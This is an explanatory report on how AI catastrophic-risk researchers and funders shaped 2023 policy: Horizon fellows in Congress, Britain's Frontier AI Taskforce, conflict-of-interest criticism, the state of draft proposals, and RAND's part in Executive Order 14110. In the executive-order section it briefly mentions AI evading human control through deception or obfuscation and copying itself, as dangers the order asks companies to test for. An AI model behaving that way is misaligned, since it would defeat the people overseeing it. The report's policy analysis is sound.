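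Licensing shows how hard it is to tell who influenced a policy. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. But Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May, Alstott had been sending a licensing plan around Congress since at least April, and Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Any of them could have influenced Blumenthal, or he could have arrived at the idea without them. Congress did not pass the framework.

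Lawmakers' opinions were easier to change than laws, and they could change back. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Representative Ted Lieu also described himself as "freaked out" in 2023. By the following year he was co-chairing the House's AI task force, and *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that he wanted to know exactly what harm he was supposed to prevent before he would legislate.

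When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot described an achievement unrelated to AI: a fellow had helped run the federal programme for free home COVID tests and masks. He expected most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people who can answer a policymaker's question. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, likewise relies on evidence about placements and careers. It found that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, but that it was too early to judge the programme's effect on their careers confidently. Neither source measures the effect on policy. The clearest case for a changed decision in Washington that year involves RAND's staff and the president's executive order, and the fellowship was not the main route to influence in that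 case.

### Britain changes its mind

Britain's change of policy was faster and easier to date. In a March 2023 white paper on AI, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply a set of broad principles, at first without any new law. In a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risks, it listed existential risk, along with biosecurity, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger. It also warned that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation.

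In April the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose system such as GPT-4.) Ministers later told Parliament that the money was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", which suggests that they were thinking about using AI at least as much as about preventing a catastrophe. Also in April, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". In June the government made him the taskforce's chair.

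The prime minister was also hearing from the companies. In May, Sunak and his officials met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at the cabinet table, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025). Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The extinction statement came out at the end of May, and Sunak announced the summit in June. The danger had been an example in a box seven months before 26 October, when Sunak spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely", according to Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023).

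In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the department he had joined had roughly 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, had recruited Rajkumar, who paused a PhD in April to work there. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. This is unusually direct testimony about one person's effect, but it is praise from a colleague in a document openly meant to recruit more researchers, and Hogarth did not say which decisions Rajkumar influenced.

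The advisory board had seven members at first:

- Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement.
- Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment who had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Three national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
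- Matt Clifford, an investor who was also helping to prepare the summit for Sunak.

The catastrophic-risk community was much more visible among the people doing the taskforce's work than on its board, where the security services had more seats than AI researchers. David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme under Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist. Other staff came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups. Hogarth calculated that the team's combined experience at the frontier of AI had risen from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tests whether models could cause a catastrophe. It also planned to work with Alstott's team at RAND.

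Clifford, an official, had been recruiting from the community in June. He told an effective altruism conference in London that anyone who cared about AI safety should think about joining the government or going on secondment. He said most people in policy did not know arguments that would be familiar to almost everyone in the room.

Most of these people arrived after Sunak's turn, so it is hard to credit them with it. The prime minister had heard directly from three chief executives, the newspapers were full of warnings, and hosting a summit offered Britain a leading role. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had watched think tanks like his petition the government for years. He doubted that they had become any better at it and thought that the world had got worse.

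They probably had more effect on what the government did next. The £100 million existed before Hogarth arrived, but its purpose shifted afterwards from building and using models to testing them for danger. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to mark its role in evaluating risk, and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had shaped the policy, and Hogarth was an investor who worked for none of the think tanks. Still, the taskforce needed researchers who had already thought about testing models for catastrophic abilities, and in the summer of 2023 most of those available came from the companies or from this community.

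CLTR's formal response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, fits this reading. It welcomed much of the March policy and noted that a lot had happened since, including greater concern about risks to society as a whole. CLTR was responding to a change in the government's thinking that was already well under way.

### The charge of undue influence

Critics objected to this network mainly because they thought that it pushed present harms off the agenda and that it served the AI companies' interests, intentionally or not.

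Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the Senate forum, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave a better argument for why this matters. He argued that Congress has very little attention to spare for technology and may act only once, so a hearing or clause devoted to one set of risks is unavailable for the other. He wanted to use the same policy window, in Kingdon's sense, for different risks.

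The argument about companies starts with personal and financial ties, of which there were plenty:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before.
- Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.
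- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Matheny became one of five trustees of a body that helps to govern Anthropic in September 2023, while running RAND.

Raji feared that licensing would suit such companies because few others could afford to comply. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that affected their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

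In Britain, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* raised similar questions. DeepMind's co-founders had invested in Clifford's company, Google had given about $10 million to Bengio's institute, and Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. The department did not answer when the journalists asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. In its report, the taskforce said only that appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest.

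Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, rejected the idea that its funders or grantees were acting for money. He said that the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and did not buy shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. On licensing, Levine argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Levine and Raji could both be right, because licensing would give an advantage to start-ups that stay below the licensing threshold but impose the cost of complying on those that want to compete with OpenAI.

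The companies also disagreed with each other. Altman had asked for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them publicly in June because they looked like "picking winners". A network that served both companies would have had trouble deciding what to lobby for.

Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that it takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. He added that some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of those companies. He also told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for a belief in long-term risks.

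That last claim does not fit the first cohort very well. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the 2021 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among three things selectors would look for. Candidates also had to explain on the application form how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals, according to a quotation from the form in a forum discussion titled *Technology Policy Fellowship*. By August 2022 the programme had softened its wording, saying that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Sharing a funder's interests is a looser requirement than believing that AI may kill everyone, and the first fellows were a mixed group, but it was still a test of some kind.

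Horizon was also less independent of its first funder than it sounded. Zwetsloot did not answer when the reporters asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The other grants listed for that year total less than $300,000. The critics' case on secrecy is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, their hosts and the size of the grant, although someone who met a fellow in a Senate office might not have known to look for this information.

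The claim about crowding out is the hardest to settle because nobody has measured what Congress would otherwise have discussed. People concerned about present harms also had access to government. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, Raji attended the Senate forum, and several civil rights groups briefed Congress in late September, with Senator Cory Booker in attendance. Raji still thought they were outmatched, because the other side had more money and was far better coordinated. If so, the advantage did not produce a statute in 2023, when Congress passed neither a licensing law for advanced AI nor a general law against algorithmic discrimination.

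## Which policy proposals were ready for legislators?

By early 2023 the community had collected several hundred policy ideas, but it had almost nothing that a member of Congress could introduce as a bill. A proposal goes through roughly four stages on the way:

1. A research idea. Somebody thinks that a measure, such as keeping track of large clusters of AI chips, might reduce the danger.
2. A recommendation. A person or organisation publicly asks a government or a company to adopt it.
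3. A specified policy. Somebody has decided whom the rule covers, which agency enforces it, what powers and money that agency has, and what happens to anyone who breaks the rule.
4. Statutory text with a sponsor. Somebody has turned the policy into the wording of a bill, and a legislator has introduced it.

A single researcher can produce an idea. The third stage requires people who know how agencies work and are willing to choose a number and defend it, and the fourth requires a politician.

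### Ideas collected before the surge

Rethink Priorities ran a survey for Open Philanthropy in October and November 2022 to try to sort the ideas. The think tank saw a shortage of "strategic clarity" (enough understanding to tell which goals are worth pursuing) as one of the field's main obstacles. The 107 respondents gave their views on funding each of 53 "intermediate goals", described their overall plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, and estimated how likely a catastrophe was and when such AI would arrive.

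Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. By that definition, all 53 goals were still some way from being policies, and the respondents were helping to decide which ones deserved more work.

Little about the survey's answers is public. When Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out, it described the questions but not the findings. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow rules about sharing its contents. One of the survey's authors approved every request, usually within a day, and in July opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the author's view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached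 its limit on individual readers. The sharing rules stayed, and the public announcement still has no ranking of the 53 goals. The author later regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT and the policy windows it opened, and warned readers to expect "some odd omissions".

Rethink Priorities was also building a database of policy ideas, mainly for the United States. Abi Olvera compiled 443 of them between mid-2022 and early 2023 from private documents, correspondence, public reports and another group's list. Each idea could have scores for impact, feasibility and specificity, but Rethink Priorities cautioned that people had given most of the scores quickly, without expertise or careful analysis. The database had no column for the harm an idea might do. Access went mainly to people at organisations concerned with existential risk, so most legislators could not see the largest catalogue of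 proposals. Access was limited because some contributors had never meant their ideas for publication and outsiders might have taken a listing as an endorsement.

### What advocates offered in the spring and summer of 2023

A few ideas were further along. In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek published a blueprint for an American AI regulator, and in August 2022 CLTR and several Anthropic employees wrote a detailed proposal for governments to monitor computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) cited both. The institute published the paper on 12 April as a follow-up to its pause letter and revised it a week later.

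The institute made seven recommendations: compulsory outside audits, control over access to large amounts of computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaks of models, more money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Some of the details were specific. Developers of general-purpose systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. If governments set up national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources would go to safety. But the institute did not say how much computing power would trigger an audit or a risk assessment, who would accredit the auditors, or how much research money it wanted. It left the threshold for regulation to the new agencies, which did not yet exist in the United States. It also conceded that governments might not manage all this within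 a six-month pause.

Five days later, on 17 April, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), explaining that many people had been asking him for policy ideas. Two years earlier he had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly help. He now tentatively favoured licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of chips, along with compulsory testing, incident reporting, security features on chips, clearer liability, and a way to shut down a data centre quickly. He also wanted a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing companies could work together on safety.

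Muehlhauser said that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of these ideas in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately, although experts had begun drafting details for most. He thought none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might prove harmful on balance. The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND was sending to congressional staff the same month may have been more detailed, but RAND described it as unfinished too.

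GovAI contributed evidence of agreement among experts. Its paper *Towards best practices in AGI safety* came out in May 2023, and Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarised it in *New Survey* on 5 June. They had invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one replied. Seven practices had the support of 98% of respondents, including risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, and attempts by outside experts to make a model misbehave. Average support across all the practices was 85.2%.

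The sample was not neutral. GovAI chose the experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and of the 33 who let it publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Company employees agreed with the statements more strongly on average than academics or people from civil society did, so support came from inside the industry as well as outside it.

The respondents were also judging what companies ought to do, not what the law should require. They could agree that companies should commission audits of "powerful models" without agreeing on what counts as powerful or what should happen when a model fails. Most measures that involved telling a government were less popular. When Schuett and colleagues ranked the 50 statements by average agreement, registering large training runs with a state body came 43rd and notifying one before releasing a model came 46th, though both had more support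 than opposition. Reporting accidents to governments and other companies came 10th. The researchers wrote that the details still needed working out.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the July paper that CLTR took to Downing Street, contained the most developed proposal of the period. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting rules that would let regulators see what companies were building, and enforcement, possibly through fines or licences. A licence could be required only to release a model, as with a new medicine, or also to develop one, as with experimental aircraft. The authors thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous work, once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They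 wrote that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

The group's hardest problem was deciding which models to cover. It wanted to regulate models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. But if the rules start at the development stage, a company has to know whether they apply before training, when there is no model to test. Some of the group preferred to cover any developer pushing past the existing frontier, for example by using more computing power than any released model had needed, which a company can work out in advance. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it. The group found none of the definitions it considered fully satisfying, and admitted that its own was too imprecise for a regulation. The executive order in October would set a numerical threshold. The group also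 declined to recommend an agency, though it called this "a very important question".

| Date | Proposal | Stage | Main decisions still to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2022 | Rethink Priorities, 53 goals | Research ideas | Which goals to pursue |
| 12 April 2023 | Future of Life Institute, seven measures | Recommendations, with liability partly specified | Thresholds, auditors, budgets |
| 17 April 2023 | Muehlhauser, 12 ideas | Tentative recommendations | Most details, and whether each would help |
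| May 2023 | Schuett and colleagues, 50 practices | Recommendations to companies | Which models, and how to enforce |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, standards, reporting and possible licences | Recommendations, with several options for specifying them | Definition of a covered model, and the agency |

None of the five reached the third stage. The community improved its proposals quickly, since the July paper is far more careful than anything it published in April, but it did this work when the policy window was already open.

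### What Congress did with them

Senators were no further along. On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer announced his SAFE framework, which stood for security, accountability, foundations (democratic values) and explain (people should be able to find out why an AI system gave an answer). These were aims, and Schumer promised prompt legislation but left the measures for later. An August article on The Lowdown Blog (2023) observed that knowing you will do something is different from knowing what you will do, and that most proposals from government leaders were broad ideas or requests for more study.

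Schumer's group of four senators set out to educate the Senate first. They held three briefings in the summer, ending with the first classified all-senator briefing solely on AI. In the autumn they hosted nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with executives, researchers, unions and campaigners. One of the last two, in December, dealt with guarding against AI risks, including doomsday scenarios. This forum gave the community a chance to be heard on its central subject, but it came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

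The forums did not produce a bill, and the senators had not designed them to. In May 2024, eleven months after Schumer's speech set out aims, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its recommendations in *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. The roadmap explained that the group had meant to complement the committees, since AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. The group's four senators left most of the drafting to those committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

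Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley moved faster, announcing a framework on 8 September 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates it to the day before in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit them, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Victims could sue AI companies over violations of privacy or civil rights and other harms.

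Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* included licensing, testing, audits, incident reporting, liability, a new agency and export controls on advanced models, all of which had appeared in the community's papers that spring and summer. It left out Muehlhauser's more technical proposals, such as the tracking of chips within the United States, off switches for data centres and an antitrust exemption. The framework also included protections for children and a ban on deepfake pornography made without consent, which reflected concerns from outside the community.

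The overlap does not show who persuaded the senators, because the idea of licensing came from several sources, including Sam Altman's testimony. CSET pointed to its own part in the discussion, as its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software. The senators also went further than some of the researchers by giving GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that licensing existing models might be excessive.

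At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation". It was about a page long and did not define "sophisticated", set penalties, or specify where the oversight body would sit or who would pay for it. CSET noted that somebody first had to define the kinds of safety and harm that a licence would cover. The Center for AI Policy, which Green-Lowe later ran, endorsed the licensing plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) on 24 October and urged lawmakers to codify it. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but no licensing bill followed that year.

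The lack of finished draft legislation is one reason Congress passed no major law. Congress spent the months of greatest attention on briefings and forums, and in 2024 its attention shifted to the election. But a finished draft might not have been enough. By the end of 2023, members of both chambers had introduced bills that would have required more transparency from AI developers, and none became law. Licensing was more controversial than transparency, and even the frontier AI companies disagreed about it.

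### Orphaned ideas or unsettled ones?

In the 2025 essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blamed a shortage of people, and argued that the field's preference for research had left it with a long list of "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody had fleshed out or was promoting to politicians. Four of the eleven that Green-Lowe listed had been on the lists of April 2023: an antitrust exemption, strict liability, monitoring of computing power, and public money for safety research. Researchers had suggested the antitrust exemption as early as 2021, yet by Green-Lowe's account nobody had even drafted the letter that a Justice Department official would need to sign.

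The best evidence for this view is what Green-Lowe's group learned when it drafted a model bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office, a question the July 2023 paper had left open. The group found that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, was not a regulator and did not want to host an enforcement body. It concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new office. Someone reading academic papers would probably not have discovered this.

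The same group's experience also supports the opposite view. One of its founders wanted to make AI companies carry insurance, and the group had people willing to draft and promote the policy. But it never worked out how much cover to require, how large the deductible could be or which harms to exclude. Answering those questions would have taken research into the insurance industry.

Some of the proposals might also have been mistakes. One reader of Green-Lowe's list replied that a field should have many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. For example, Muehlhauser, a specialist at the advocates' main funder, weakly favoured American subsidies for chipmaking and AI research in early 2022. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably speed up AI.

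People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what to ask for. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy objectives depend greatly on a person's broad view of how humanity could get through the arrival of powerful AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build up their ability to act, which differs considerably from licensing developers now. The head of the think tank CeSIA, however, argued in mid-2026 that advocates had plenty of clear requests ready and that political will was scarce. But the same writer complained that safety advocates were much less united in their demands than industry lobbyists, and urged them to settle on a few.

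Each explanation is right for some policies. For testing, outside audits and incident reporting, the GovAI survey found near-consensus on the aim by May 2023. The remaining work was largely the kind that lawyers and former congressional staff do, so more of them would probably have helped. For licensing, the experts had not agreed on which models to cover or whether to start immediately, and a drafter would have had to decide both questions for them. Drafting can force such decisions, as it did over the choice of department, but it can also write a bad decision into law, which is a real risk when the drafter has little evidence to work from.

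### Federal text since 2023

More of these ideas have now reached the fourth stage. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* records that Mitt Romney and several colleagues released a framework for extreme AI risks in April 2024. In December they introduced a bill to create a new office in the Commerce Department, the arrangement Green-Lowe's group had settled on. Romney retired within weeks, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

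In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. The bill takes up part of Muehlhauser's idea for security features on chips. Green-Lowe supported the bill but noted that it was not entirely clear how the location check would work.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, two years after their framework. The text, which Senator Hawley's office published, settles several questions that everyone had left open in 2023. It covers models above a training-compute threshold (a stated number of arithmetic operations), puts the Department of Energy in charge of testing them before release, and penalises companies that do not take part. It is narrower than the framework and replaces the independent licensing body with a federal testing programme.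 The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

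## How did catastrophic-risk researchers shape the 2023 US executive order on AI?

Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk in 2023, but on 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to act on AI. Several of its provisions resemble recommendations that Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND had already made in public, and RAND has confirmed that its researchers gave policymakers technical help with the order. This is probably the clearest American example of the community affecting what a government did that year. It is much less clear how much of the order RAND wrote, or whether the White House would have done roughly the same thing anyway.

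### What the order asked of companies

Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains the main provisions on catastrophic risk. They cover "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models whose abilities could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three examples of such abilities are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is the community's central worry. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if the company adds safeguards to the version it releases.

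The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done about the problems.

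The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on specific dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and a model's ability to copy itself. These clauses did not let the government stop the release of a model that did badly on them.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues had been unable to settle which models such rules should cover. The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them, and in the meantime set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted as large if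 its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second together.

Dividing the model threshold by the cluster threshold gives a million seconds, so a cluster just large enough to report could train a reportable model in about 11.6 days at its theoretical top speed. Large training runs tend to achieve about 40% of top speed, so the training would more likely take about a month. At top speed, the same cluster could reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

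An executive order can create new duties for companies only if the president uses a power that Congress has already granted. To require the reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure supplies for national defence. The Act lets the government collect information from industry, which is probably one reason the order required reports instead of licences. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that even this stretched the Act beyond its text and history, because disclosing test results has little to do with producing or stockpiling goods.

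The rules for cloud computing were based on a different legal authority, the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations, and the rules would also cover customers who rented the machines through a foreign reseller.

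The executive order used research funding to get DNA suppliers to screen their sales. Some companies make custom DNA for laboratories, and the fear is that somebody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus from them. Under the order, the White House science office was to write a framework for screening both purchases and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

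Most of the order did not concern catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), which drew on line-by-line tracking of the order, counted 150 requirements for federal bodies. Only 23, or 15%, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even those 23 included fairly ordinary matters, such as a report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks. Another 21 requirements were about hiring and keeping AI specialists in government, and the rest covered subjects such as civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, workers and immigration. But the count gives a short report the same weight as a major new regulation. The safety section was also more urgent, with deadlines for 90% of its requirements, compared with 72% across the order.

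### What RAND proposed and what the White House adopted

The public record begins before the community's funding at RAND surged. On 8 March 2023, six days before the release of GPT-4, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also suggested considering a regulatory framework for AI, but gave no numbers for either proposal.

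On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asked the House Science Committee to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. On 19 September, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, using the same figure for training runs. Alstott noted that 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system.

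The table compares these recommendations with the order.

| Provision in the order | Closest RAND recommendation | Main difference | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | Matheny wanted reports, and Alstott suggested compulsory security, at the same threshold | Companies describe their security but need not meet a standard | Earlier proposals to monitor computing power |
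| Threshold of 10^23 for biological models | None in either man's testimony | | Unclear |
| Reports on large clusters | Both wanted them | A much higher threshold | Earlier proposals to monitor computing power |
| Red-team results | Both wanted tests before release, and Alstott wanted independent assessment | Companies report their own results, and no agency can hold a model back | The companies' voluntary commitments |
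| Cloud-customer reports | Both wanted checks on customers training large models | Foreign customers only | An order of January 2021 on cloud services |
| DNA synthesis screening | Alstott wanted it to be compulsory | A condition of federal research funding | Existing voluntary federal guidance |

The figure of 10^26 is the best evidence in the texts of the researchers' influence, because Matheny gave Congress the exact number four months before Biden signed the order. It is weaker evidence than it seems, since anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models would have chosen the same one. According to Alstott, 10^25 would have covered models that companies had already trained, while 10^27 might have covered nothing for years.

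The White House appears to have calculated the cluster threshold itself. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the number format most common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold. Matheny had suggested 1,000 chips and Alstott 10,000. If officials took the idea of requiring reports on clusters from RAND, they raised the threshold to at least ten times what either man had proposed.

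### The accounts of the drafting

Similar wording shows only that RAND could have influenced the order, so accounts from people closer to the drafting matter more. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was speaking to his own staff, who had no power over the order, and he had some reason to make their work sound important. He also claimed only that the analyses "informed" the action, which could mean anything from providing a briefing paper to writing a page of legal text.

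In December Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a larger part in the order. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter interview with Bordelon, described RAND staff as having shaped parts of it. Bordelon had also obtained audio of a meeting at which other RAND employees expressed concern about its work on AI. Some feared that RAND, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, had become a way to put effective altruism's ideas into policy. RAND said the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations.

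Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the Politico report on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz asked for a detailed explanation of RAND's role and the names of everyone who had advised the government on the order.

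Cruz's letter was a political attack that presented the order as part of a campaign of censorship. Its account of the drafting comes from Politico, so it is not independent evidence. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help in drafting, which overstates the quoted remarks.

Cruz added the claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. Five have some counterpart in the order, but each counterpart is weaker or narrower than what Alstott recommended. The sixth was a safe harbour that would let companies share safety problems with each other and the government without being penalised, and the order's rules on large models contain nothing like it. The biggest gap is in independent review. Alstott wanted outside assessors to examine the most advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, with the possibility of holding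 back unsafe ones. Congress had been debating licences of roughly this kind, but the order didn't include them.

RAND gave its account again in 2025, when a spokesperson told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but RAND researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with Matheny's remark to his staff if he was describing his colleagues' work.

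The accounts agree that officials asked RAND for help and that its researchers provided it. Politico and RAND disagree about how close that help came to drafting, and only the drafts could settle that. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a second-hand summary of the Politico report, goes further than even Cruz did, saying that RAND's consulting extended to "drafting the final documents". Any particular clause can be traced to RAND only by inference, from its similarity to the testimony. That inference is fairly strong for the 10^26 threshold and for DNA screening, which had little to do with the rest of the AI debate, but weak for the biological threshold and the phrase about evading human control, because neither appears in the testimony.

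### Other influences on the order

The White House had its own reasons to act. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, described months of meetings, including two of the cabinet and two of the president's science advisory council. Biden was particularly worried about faked voices and images, so he gave priority to labelling AI-generated content. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film with him at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president plenty more to worry about. The story shows that Biden did not need a think tank to learn that an AI system might escape control, although aides tell such stories to flatter a president on the day of an announcement.

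The administration was hearing from other people too. ABC News reported that Barack Obama spoke to company leaders, campaigners and academics to help shape its approach. Boak and O'Brien also reported pressure from civil rights groups and labour unions, which helps explain why the order dealt with so much besides catastrophe. The order built on promises that leading companies had made to the White House earlier in the year, including some about safety testing. Its requirement to report test results could have come from those promises as easily as from RAND.

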